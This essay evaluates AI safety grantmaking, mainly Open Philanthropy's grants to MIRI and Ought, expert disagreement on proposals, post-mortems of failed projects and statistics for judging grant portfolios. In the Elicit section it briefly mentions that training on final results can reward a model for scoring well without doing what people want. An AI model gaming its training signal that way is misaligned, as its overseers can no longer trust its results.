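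The 20 years run until 2036. Deep learning has advanced enormously since the grant, but nobody at Open Philanthropy could have known that it would, so its later progress cannot make the 2016 decision a mistake. It would have been a mistake to underrate deep learning on the evidence available in 2016, but without a number nobody can tell whether the staff did.

In 2017, Dewey published a related estimate that this kind of research, once mature, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He did not estimate the chance that it would ever mature, so his view implied a less than 10% chance of a hit. He wanted to fund some of the work anyway, because hardly anyone else would, but he was ambivalent about paying MIRI to do more of it. Colleagues disputed parts of his reasoning, and he thought he had very likely misjudged something on the evidence he already had.

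### The 2017 renewal: one very good review

In October 2017, well before the planned reassessment, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction, the result that MIRI had kept confidential the year before. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer, a machine learning researcher, as interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding, and said it had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

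The decision to give $3.75 million with only one review in support was consistent with what the funder had written in 2016. The staff had noted then that MIRI considered logical induction better than its older work, and that they would remain unsure until they could study a written version. They had added that they would probably give more if a good argument for MIRI's research emerged. The review also only had to support the claim that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast can make that believable without making success likely. Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving had treated the lack of any experienced supporter as a bad sign, and that concern no longer applied.

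However, a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one. If ten distinguished researchers each independently had a 5% chance of admiring a worthless program, the chance that at least one would admire it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. How much the review counts as evidence therefore depends on how many equally qualified people had already looked at MIRI's work and were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many there were.

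The decision to give more was reasonable. The three-year term is harder to defend, because it committed the funder until 2020 and so made the reassessment it had planned for 2018 much less consequential.

### The research MIRI turned to

In 2017, while Open Philanthropy was weighing logical induction, MIRI began new lines of research. In a December update, MIRI (2020) said this work had aimed at "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and at forms of machine reasoning that people could see into. Soares described the goal as a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. MIRI kept most of this work private. It continued to publish other research but warned that this was not representative of the whole.

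The advisers read different papers in 2016, before the new directions existed, and the enthusiast of 2017 had praised logical induction. General support allows this kind of switch, and Karnofsky's working principles favor giving strong leaders money with few conditions. But the switch also means that the best evidence Open Philanthropy published about MIRI's research concerned work that was no longer MIRI's main effort.

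### The 2019 and 2020 grants: amounts without reasons

Open Philanthropy let a committee set the amounts of the next two grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several grantees, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It wanted less idiosyncratic judgments, but it did not require members to agree because it thought consensus would leave too little room for individual judgment.

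Averaging the votes may be a sensible way to set the size of a grant, but it leaves little for anyone judging the grant later to examine. If three members voted for $4 million, $8 million and $11 million, the grant would be about $7.7 million, which none of them had proposed, and each might have had a different reason for their vote. Open Philanthropy openly said it tried the committee because it found it hard to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them properly, and because it suspected that other donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It closed the committee in February 2022.

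Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists alignment research, a summer fellows program, workshops and internships as the planned activities. It refers readers to the committee and the earlier write-ups for the reasoning, and says the staff still saw the pros and cons in those write-ups in much the same way. The funder added money to the award that November. Its page for the 2020 grant repeats the reference almost word for word. Neither page discusses the private research or reports the reassessment planned for 2018.

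The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received until then. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it came to $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets (MIRI, 2020). *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Good Ventures, 2020) puts Good Ventures' share of the grant at $6,243,750. The rest was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and other funders covered the gap.

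In December 2019, two months before this award, MIRI said publicly that it was making steady progress on the new directions but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. This was the most relevant public evidence available, and a funder about to make its largest grant to MIRI should have asked about it. Perhaps the committee did. Its members may have seen private results that justified the full amount, or they may have relied on MIRI's reputation, and the published reasons are consistent with either.

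### What "largely failed" says about each grant

In December 2020, ten months after the award, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed." He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He thought MIRI had been moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. He did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

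How we should judge Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the work depends on why it did not pay off. If the subject proved too hard, that is a risk a hits-based funder accepts. Poor execution would count against Open Philanthropy's judgment of MIRI's staff, because general support depends on that judgment. A flaw in the theory would count against the grants only if a competent reviewer could have found it beforehand, and there is no public sign that Open Philanthropy asked anyone to check for one.

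The 2016 grant has little bearing on this, since it was a one-year award made before the new directions began. The failure also doesn't prove that the 2016 advisers were right, because they had judged different research. Their forecast about deep learning is still relevant, because MIRI's new approach also avoided the methods by which most AI was improving. It too was likely to lose its value if those methods succeeded first, and Soares gave the shortage of time as part of the reason for stopping. Open Philanthropy had known since 2016 that this was the main risk for Agent Foundations. It could have asked in 2019 and 2020 how the new research would be useful if deep learning succeeded soon, but its grant pages contain no answer.

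The 2017 decision was fairly well justified. The funder had new evidence and said how far it trusted it, and in October 2017 the new research directions were too recent to be called a failure. The 2019 decision is harder to defend, because the funder gave more money even though the public case had not changed and it had planned to demand a better one by then.

The 2020 grant has the weakest record of the four, and would even if the research had succeeded. Open Philanthropy committed fifteen times as much as in 2016 and admitted that it had vetted the grant less than it wanted to. That is a reason to distrust the decision, but it doesn't show that the odds were bad. Not all the money went into the failed project, since about half was for 2021, by which time MIRI was looking for other approaches. A grantee that openly gives up on a project within a year is using unrestricted money more or less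 as its donors would hope.

### How much an expert's opinion is worth beforehand

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money even though its advisers' opinions leaned against doing so. Whether that was a reasonable risk depends on how well experts can judge alignment research before anyone has done it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much such experts agree with each other. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals for empirical safety projects. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The measure of agreement was how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair they had not talked to.

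Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence, but only 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone did not improve agreement. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them.

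Transcripts of the discussions suggest some reasons why experts differ. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% somebody had misread the proposal.

These figures measure agreement between experts. Nobody carried out the projects, so nobody knows which proposals were better. Experts can have some skill and still disagree often. Two judges who each pick the better proposal 62% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Nor would high agreement prove skill, because people trained in the same small field can share the same mistake.

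A commenter in a discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. That figure is right, since they had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for 15 proposals. Dewey spent about 600 times as long on MIRI's agenda. Careful reviewers should do better than hurried ones, but Agent Foundations was also far stranger to assess than a short experimental project.

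For the MIRI grants, this suggests treating one expert's opinion as weak evidence. If the reviewer who admired logical induction was right about such things 62% of the time, the review should have raised an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to 62%. The 2016 process deserves more trust because it involved many readers, long discussion and a funder that recorded how sure it was. Still, experts disagree about alignment research often enough that a funder is not reckless to go against most of its advisers if the sum is modest and it writes down its reasons.

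### When there is no record to judge

Most alignment grants have no public explanation comparable to the 2016 page. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, another alignment organization, $10.7 million over 18 months. The public explanation gave only the amount, the period, the purpose and a one-line description of the grantee.

The most sweeping criticism of this habit comes from the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025 after several funders turned it down. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the large AI safety funders judge applications by intuition and apply no formal criteria to most grants for AI governance, meaning work on laws and policy. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas and doubted its political skills, but gave no score or benchmark for either. He wants funders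 to write down their criteria, give points for each, and explain in writing whenever they overrule the total score. He has an obvious grievance, but he quoted the letters in full and showed the funders a draft, and he says none of their corrections affected his main point.

Most of the replies he reports defend informality. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that it deliberately employed people with different principles, and doubted that any functional fund in the world had formalized criteria. A colleague had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but came to think this was too difficult to do correctly. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would chase the targets, for example by filling their calendars with pointless meetings with congressional staff.

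The criticism is somewhat overstated. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of considerations for governance grants, including an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, though it weighs them "holistically." The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. But they have no common rule for scoring, so one manager's 3 may mean something quite different from another's.

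Rubrics would be fairer to applicants and might expose a funder's unexamined preferences. They would be less useful for judging whether a failed grant had been a good decision, because later events can't disprove a score of four out of five for strategic judgment as they can a forecast about deep learning. The 2016 page on MIRI contains no scores, but ten years later readers can still tell what the staff believed, what they doubted and where they left out a number that mattered.

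Open Philanthropy may have written an explanation that it never published. Karnofsky said in 2017 that its internal write-ups were supposed to include predictions with probabilities. If the committee or the staff made any for the 2020 grant to MIRI, publishing them now would be more useful for judging whether the grant was a good bet than anything that has happened to the research since.

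## What ended programs left behind: post-mortems, spin-offs and negative results

A program that misses its main aim may still produce something useful, such as a negative result, a piece of software or an honest account of what went wrong. Nearly every project leaves something behind, even a badly chosen one, so these by-products support the original funding decision only if the funder could have expected them and they were worth the money. Founders and funders often cite them as proof that a program was worth funding, and sometimes they are right.

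### The price of finding out

Negative results have the best claim, because decision theory offers a way to price them. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to make a later decision better because of what was learned. Suppose a funder is considering a $10 million program with a 20% chance of being worth $60 million and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. If it funds the program outright, its expected net gain, in millions of dollars, is

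0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2.

Now suppose a $1 million pilot would reveal whether the program will work. The funder pays for the pilot and goes ahead only if the answer is yes, so its expected net gain is

0.2 × (60 − 10) − 1 = 9.

The pilot is clearly the best choice because it removes an 80% chance of wasting $10 million. That saves $8 million on average, so the funder should pay at most that much for the answer. But the answer will be no 80% of the time, so anyone who looks only at outcomes will count four in five such pilots as failures.

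Real pilots can give wrong results. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the program would work, the net gain falls to $5.4 million. At 60%, the gain is only $1.8 million, and the funder would do better to fund the program without a pilot.

A funder who defends a failed grant by saying it bought information therefore has to show that the negative result counts against the idea and not just against the team or the equipment, that the people who face the next decision can learn of it, and that the test was not needlessly expensive. If the funder spent $1 million on an answer it could have bought for $100,000, the other $900,000 bought no information.

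The result must also bear on a later decision. Suppose the program's chance of success is only 10%. Its expected net gain is now minus $4 million, so the funder would turn it down without a pilot. The pilot is still worth funding, with an expected gain of $4 million, because it might show that the program works. If it shows that the program doesn't work, the funder turns the program down, as it would have done anyway, and the result saves no money. The grant is defensible because the result could have changed a decision, but anyone who claims that the negative result itself did good has to name a decision that it did change.

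### Ought's bet on small steps

The nonprofit Ought is a good case for applying these conditions, because it set out to test one idea, got an unclear answer and went on to build a popular product. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it to use machine learning to help people think. It studied factored cognition, which means solving a hard reasoning problem by splitting it into small steps that someone can carry out and check without knowing the wider problem.

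The idea mattered for alignment because of a proposal by Paul Christiano, the technical adviser who also took part in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. In his scheme, many copies of a weak but trustworthy AI divide a problem among themselves. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, then repeat the process with that model. The scheme depends on hard problems splitting well into smaller ones. If they don't, developers will have a strong incentive to build powerful AI by another method that may be less safe. Ought tested the idea with people in place of the AI.

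Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018. *Ought — General Support (2018)* briefly explains why. The staff considered the research important and neglected, Christiano was excited about it and they trusted his judgment, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and change his plans. They also saw minor signs of a well-run organization, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. Ought expected to begin with concepts and prototypes and move toward applications later, depending on how the research went. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, would lean strongly toward renewal if Ought made research progress that impressed him and the technical advisers, and other measures of success mattered less.

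Christiano's support was sincere but not independent. He gave Ought money in 2018 and another $900,000 in a later round, and he eventually sat on its board, which few people would do without believing in the idea. But he had helped to invent the idea, so he was likely to overrate it, and the grant page names no other expert who had assessed the research. Open Philanthropy did disclose that he was both its adviser and a donor to Ought.

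### What the experiments found

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a programming relay that Ought ran in late 2018, in which 103 volunteers took turns on mathematical puzzles. Each player had ten minutes before someone new took over the notes and code. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem, compared with the 20 to 90 minutes one player would have needed alone. In the longest chain, 41 people in succession failed to find a one-line bug that probably kept them from the answer.

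Goldhaber, who led the project, thought the relay's failures showed little about factored cognition, even though they look like a clear "no." The choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused them, and most players were beginners at this kind of work who might have improved with practice. He did come away with ideas about how to design software for it. As a test of factored cognition, the relay resembled the pilot that is right only 60% of the time, though it was exploratory and relied on volunteers.

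Ought then switched from asking people to split up tasks to asking them to split up the evaluation of experts' work, according to its October update (Ought, 2019). More than 60 participants were putting in a total of over 150 hours a week.

Ought published the main results in January 2020. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and did not see the review. The claim passed only if the judges, taken together, found every step likely to be valid. Ought analyzed 49 of these arguments, using 2,722 judgments.

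With the most favorable rule for combining the judges' answers, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the data. Two other reported rules were right 59% and 55% of the time, and judges who saw the claim without any evidence could also reach 55% under a rule chosen after the fact. The most important question for the alignment scheme was whether splitting an argument more finely makes the verdict more reliable. Arguments with an extra layer of smaller claims did slightly better than arguments without one, 69% against 65%, but Ought said the difference was not significant.

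Ought openly called the method brittle, traced the errors to causes such as overly complex steps and badly chosen claims, and proposed remedies it had not yet tried. It also released the full dataset. Outsiders could therefore easily learn the result, but they could not tell what it meant. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), considered the experiments inconclusive. He could find no later update, and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

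One participant in an online discussion of Ought suggested that results like these arose because Ought chose tests that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, rather than tests that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. A funder can reasonably pay for such a test in the hope that it succeeds, but can't then defend the grant by citing a negative result.

Language models later made related tests much easier to run. *Factored Cognition*, from the open-source AI group EleutherAI, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with one, two or three levels of nesting. The model got 66%, 39% and 17% of them right when it worked step by step, and 15%, 4% and under 2% when it had to answer directly. Splitting the problems helped a great deal, but errors accumulated because one wrong step spoils the final answer. The test was narrow, but it measured how accuracy changed with depth, which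 Ought had been unable to settle. Ought can't fairly be blamed for working with people in 2018, when language models were far weaker.

### The larger grants and the move to Elicit

After 2018, Open Philanthropy gave Ought much more money but explained its grants much less. In November 2019 it awarded $1,000,000 over two years and said little beyond calling the research relevant to alignment. In January 2020 it added $1,593,333, for which *Ought — General Support (2020)* refers readers to the earlier write-ups and to the same committee that set the later MIRI grants. Together the two grants came to about five times the initial 2018 grant. They were part of a $3.8 million round, whose donors Ought (2020) described as taking a long-term and "hits-based" approach.

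The January grant was awkwardly timed. Ought published its inconclusive results that same month, and in late 2020 it wrote that it had finished these experiments at the end of 2019. Open Philanthropy had made renewal conditional on impressive research progress, but its public pages don't show whether Dewey or the advisers were impressed. They may have discussed it privately. They may also have wanted to fund the next stage regardless of what the last one had shown. That could have been a good reason, but Open Philanthropy didn't give it publicly.

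The next stage was Elicit, which began in 2020 as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarize scientific papers. In 2023 Ought turned it into a separate public benefit corporation, which raised $9 million. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, kept a stake in it, and expected to do very little itself for the next few years (Ought, 2023). Most of Ought's staff moved to the company. Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users at the time, and now says on its home page, *AI for research & decision-making*, that over 5 million researchers trust it.

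### Did Elicit serve alignment?

Ought's supporters and critics disagreed about whether this was still alignment work. In April 2022, Ought argued that it was. Developers usually train AI on final results, which can reward a model for scoring well without doing what people want. Elicit instead combined small steps that people could understand and supervise. If a product built this way could compete with ordinary systems, other developers might copy the safer design out of self-interest. Ought also hoped that better reasoning tools would help people manage the arrival of powerful AI.

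Ought's early endorsements had been for testing Christiano's ideas, and one reader could not see what Elicit, a research assistant, had to do with alignment. Another worried that careless or selfish people would also use Elicit, and asked whether Ought had considered focusing less on commercial success and more on safe design. Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product, though seventeen months later Elicit was a company with outside investors. Ought also said it expected Elicit to help safety more than it sped up AI development, but admitted that it was not yet supporting safety researchers very well.

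Ought's argument was reasonable, and Elicit did continue the old research in that it also split large questions into small ones. But in 2022 Ought had named two marks of success for Elicit: it should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and help people learn how to build safe AI from understandable steps. The number of users is weak evidence for the first and no evidence for the second. It would be better evidence if a major AI developer adopted process-based training because of Elicit.

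The 2018 grant case makes it possible to separate the benefits Open Philanthropy foresaw from those that turned up afterwards.

| Benefit | In the 2018 case? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about factored cognition | Yes, the main reason for the grant | Inconclusive experiments |
| Public results and code | Yes | Detailed write-ups and an open dataset |
| A founder willing to change plans | Yes | New experiments in 2019, a new product in 2020 |
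| A practical reasoning tool | Partly, as a later stage that depended on the research | Elicit |
| A stake in an investor-backed company | No | Ought holds one, of uncertain value |

Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for Elicit, because it had bet on a flexible founder who wanted to build tools for thinking. The stake in the company was a windfall. It may eventually pay for more research, but nobody gave that as a reason for the grant in 2018, so Open Philanthropy deserves no credit for it.

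The first grant was a good decision. It gave the funder an early look at an important and neglected idea for a modest sum, and the funder said what it would ask next. The 2020 grant is harder to defend, for much the same reason as the MIRI grant awarded a month later. Elicit's popularity doesn't make it a better decision, and nobody has shown that Elicit reduced the risk from AI enough to count as a hit.

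### Three founders explain their failures

Ought never wrote a full account of why factored cognition stopped being its main experimental program. Other founders have published more candid post-mortems of smaller projects.

*Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023) describes AISafety.com, a start-up that planned to automate office work with GPT-3 and collect data from its customers for alignment research. Elverlin suspected that language models had a general inability to reason strategically. For example, if a customer asked for delivery by a date that was just out of reach, a human clerk might bend the rules to win a very profitable order, but GPT-3 would not. He hoped to identify such limits by watching it fail at real work.

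He put $55,000 of his own money into the company and received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. After 18 months, his main customer had started a competing project, Microsoft was preparing to add language models to Office, and experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had just been a weak model. He blamed the rapid progress of AI and the ordinary difficulties of start-ups. He thought that each outside obstacle was hard to predict but that some were bound to appear.

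AISafety.com ended both because the business stalled and because the idea looked wrong. The negative result is interpretable, but the company contributed little to it, since it would have become clear from OpenAI's next model anyway. The start-up's data would have been valuable only if it had arrived well before that model, and the company spent much of its time on a preliminary contract that produced no such data. Elverlin agreed with a commenter that he "could have failed faster" by doing some of the work by hand to test customers' interest sooner.

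His forecasts are unusually useful because he didn't have to reconstruct the odds from memory. In November 2021 he gave the company a 20% chance of success, and his colleagues agreed. The application to the fund gave a 60% chance of failure, which implies a 40% chance of success. He may have made the two estimates at different times or meant different things by failure, but either way the fund knew that the company would probably fail.

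Coordinal Research wanted to build a platform on which a safety researcher could request an experiment in plain language and get back a finished report. Its founders reasoned that AI would speed up research anyway, and that safety research ought to benefit early. After failing to win grants, they raised a $125,000 investment in 2025. One founder separated from two partners, one after the other, and made a final attempt alone in early 2026. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it.

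Coordinal's founder wrote that the project "tried too much with too little, with a little too much ego." The post-mortem also lists constant fundraising, a reluctance to show unfinished work, and AI companies that kept releasing the same tools sooner. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, but the founder had already decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. Coordinal therefore belongs mostly with the projects that stalled rather than those that closed for lack of money, though scarce money contributed.

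Coordinal left very little information for others. Newer models soon matched its benchmark scores, and nobody learned whether safety researchers would have used a finished platform. The founder suspects that a grant too small for its task may do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without letting them finish. An applicant has an obvious interest in saying so, but the same reasoning applies to pilots, since a test too small to give a reliable answer can be worse than no test.

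*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is an organizer's account of a smaller and quicker failure, the Moonshot Alignment Program, which was meant to get people working on the hardest parts of alignment for up to five weeks. It reports that 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, found that nobody else on the team could give it, and lost several more days to custom reviewing software. The reading guides also took much longer than expected. The program started two weeks late, by which time most of the applicants had gone.

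The organizer blamed the failure largely on fixable mistakes and planned to promise less, prepare for at least three months and start from existing reading lists. Because the program stalled before anyone could test its central idea, it gives good evidence that the team was not ready but almost none about whether five weeks of ambitious work can produce useful alignment research. A funder asked to pay for a second attempt should treat that question as open.

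### Closures for lack of money

Some organizations close without any verdict on their work. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so that is about 41% of everyone it called, and those who did not respond may have been less impressed. Arkose shut down after all the major funders in its area turned it down. They gave little or no explanation, so the closure does not show why they preferred other uses of their money.

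AI Safety Support, which offered coaching and other help to people entering the field, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its head had also burnt out and did not want to continue even with new funding. The fund was short of money, but a private donor who could have covered a year's costs had hesitated, assuming its silence meant it had doubts. Anyone judging the closure afterwards could make the same mistake and take the fund's lack of money as a sign that the program was poor.

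### How far to trust a post-mortem

The people who know most about why a program failed usually have the most at stake in how others see the failure. They may want another grant, a new job or some comfort. This gives them a reason to favor certain explanations, such as fixable mistakes if they plan to try again or bad timing if they don't want to doubt the idea, though those explanations may be true. MIRI's leader did better in one respect when he admitted that he didn't know which of several causes had made his research program fail.

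Founders can also take comfort in what they learned. Coordinal's founder lists new skills in cloud computing, company law and payroll, and the training program's organizer lists new friends and a better grasp of mathematics. These gains are real, but a funder should ask whether it would have paid for them beforehand. Nobody would invest $125,000 to teach an engineer how to register a company. If the grant was partly meant to train someone, the application should have said so.

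Even a candid diagnosis can miss the main cause. RAISE spent about two years trying to build an online course on AI safety and closed in 2019. In *RAISE post-mortem*, its founder advised others not to rely on volunteers, to start with money and contacts, and to consult insiders early. In November 2021 he added a note about a new course from Cambridge that looked likely to succeed. The main difference was that its organizers used existing reading material, while RAISE had written its own. He was surprised that the main difference wasn't money or seniority, and "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing material. He found this explanation only by comparing RAISE with a similar project that was going well, and a founder writing straight after a closure often can't make that comparison.

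Most failures produce no post-mortem, and those failures probably differ from the ones that do. Suppose 100 projects fail, 60 through carelessness and 40 after a sound test. If 5% of the careless teams and 30% of the others write about it, readers will see three post-mortems of careless projects and twelve of sound tests. They will conclude that 80% of failures followed a sound test, when the true figure is 40%. The bias could also run the other way if teams that made dramatic mistakes write more often because they have better stories to tell.

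Post-mortems are most reliable on details that others could check, such as dates, sums of money, attendance and forecasts made before the result. Admissions that hurt the author also deserve extra weight, because people rarely invent them. Examples are the Coordinal founder's admission of ego and Elverlin's statement that customer acquisition was probably his weak point. An author's explanation of why a project failed is better treated as a hypothesis.

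A funder could avoid much of the silence by asking every grantee for a standard one-page closing report on what the team tested, what it found, which forecasts were wrong, who has seen the results, and what anyone has done differently because of them. Grantees would still have reasons to describe their work too favorably, but careless ones could no longer go unnoticed by writing nothing.

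## Results across many grants

One failed long shot is almost no evidence against the funder that chose it, but a long series of failures can be strong evidence. A full count of hits and failures also includes projects whose founders chose not to write a post-mortem.

### How long a losing streak has to be

Suppose again that a well-chosen grant has a 10% chance of becoming a hit and a badly chosen one a 2% chance. Each funder makes either only well-chosen grants or only badly chosen ones, and each grant succeeds or fails independently. The table shows the chance that all of a funder's grants fail.

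| Grants in a row without a hit | Chance for a careful funder (10% each) | Chance for a careless funder (2% each) | Probability that the funder is careful (starting at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 30% |
| 29 | 5% | 56% | 8% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 30% | under 1% |

The careful funder's chance of having no successes doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th grant. A single success in those 29 grants wouldn't settle whether the funder was careful. The careful funder would have exactly one hit 15% of the time and the careless one 33% of the time, so this record would still be about twice as likely to come from the careless funder, unless the hit was far larger than usual.

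When Open Philanthropy began making grants, it expected to publish an in-depth review of how each one performed. It dropped the plan after finding that close tracking of individual grants was not very informative when so many were long shots. Staff switched to informal calls with grantees about every six months and reported internally on what they learned. That makes sense for any one grant, but someone still has to record each result, because judging the grants together later means adding up results that say little individually.

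Clear results were also rare. One of the clearest came from campaigns that got over 200 American companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The pledges covered about 225 million hens, and Open Philanthropy had paid most of the campaigns' cost with $3 million in grants. But it conceded that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before its money, so it is unclear whether to count the grants as a hit.

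### Grants that fail together

Alignment grants are often not independent. Suppose all 29 grants rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 20% chance of becoming a hit, and if it is false, none can. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, and the funder can still expect 2.9 hits on average. But the chance of getting none is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁹ ≈ 0.50,

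about ten times as high as before. The careless funder's figure was 56%, so 29 failures would lower an undecided judge's confidence only to 47%, roughly where a single failure would have left it. The funder has in effect made one bet 29 times.

A 2019 grant round shows how this happens. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund gave $30,000 each to three independent researchers for "deconfusion," work that tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. The same fund manager recommended all three for nearly the same reasons. He found their directions promising and learned a lot whenever he talked with them. He had co-founded a company with one of them. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of all three projects. If the manager's judgment was poor, or if conceptual work of this kind doesn't help, the three grants would probably fail together. MIRI's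 researchers might not notice the failure, because they had committed to similar work themselves.

Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI were also closer to one bet than to four, because they all relied on the judgment of the same few people and faced the same risk from early success in deep learning.

Coefficient Giving spreads its bets on when transformative AI will arrive. One of its teams plans for arrival within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates. But its recent grants vary greatly in size. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. A review that counted each of these as one grant among hundreds would not show where the money went, but weighting grants by size would make the result depend heavily on a few organizations.

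When the grants in a portfolio share premises, their results are less informative about how well the funder chooses. Shared premises don't make the portfolio worse on average, though, and concentrating on the most plausible premise may be the right choice.

### When one result outweighs the rest

Averages have a related problem. Imagine a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths and a further chance of one in a thousand of preventing 400,000. Its expected value is

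0.1 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 400,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

A funder that makes 100 such grants has about a 90% chance of seeing no giant success. In that case, its grants will prevent an average of around 100 deaths each, a fifth of their expected value of 500. If one grant is a giant success, the average rises to about 4,100, eight times the expected value. The funder will almost never see an average near 500, so its results over a decade, whether disappointing or spectacular, are a poor guide to whether its grants were worth making.

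There is some evidence that people who know the field see alignment grants this way. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value those grants, including the first one to Ought, in retrospect. Many of them placed most of the value on one grant. Before the group discussion, one researcher gave 71% of the total to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. The researchers also rated some grants as close to worthless and disagreed about how harmful some had been.

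If one grant holds 71% of the value, judging the portfolio mostly means judging that grant, and such judgments are unreliable. Each researcher first estimated the grants in two ways, by comparing them in pairs and by arranging them in a tree of comparisons. Each method produced a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer, but in many cases the same researcher's two ranges for a grant did not overlap. After an hour of discussion the group mostly agreed, which Sempere treats as only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could have produced the same result. He also tried estimating directly how much the Oxford group had reduced the risk of catastrophe, and got an answer about six times higher when he redid the calculation with ranges instead of single numbers.

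The exercise took the equivalent of three to five hours per grant. He thought that, at that rate, one or two full-time people could evaluate every grant in effective altruism each year. Rough estimates are easy to improve, and a funder spending hundreds of millions of dollars could easily afford to make them.

### Why the best-looking proposals disappoint

Even an honest and competent funder should expect its grants to do worse, on average, than it estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Every estimate contains some error, and a funder that picks the proposals with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it overestimated. This happens even if its estimates across all proposals were right on average.

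*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a simple illustration. An analyst estimates the value of three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 worthless options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.5, which is a problem for a funder choosing among hundreds of applications.

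The disappointment shrinks when one option really is much better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained an error. In their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment when the true values are 1 apart is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in that case. When the values are 3 apart, the disappointment nearly vanishes.

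Their remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is normal for options of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose proposals in some field prevent 100 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and a funder's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100. If both follow a bell curve, the funder should trust only 50² / (50² + 100²), or a fifth, of any difference from the average. A proposal that looks as if it would prevent 500 deaths should then count as

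100 + 0.2 × (500 − 100) = 180.

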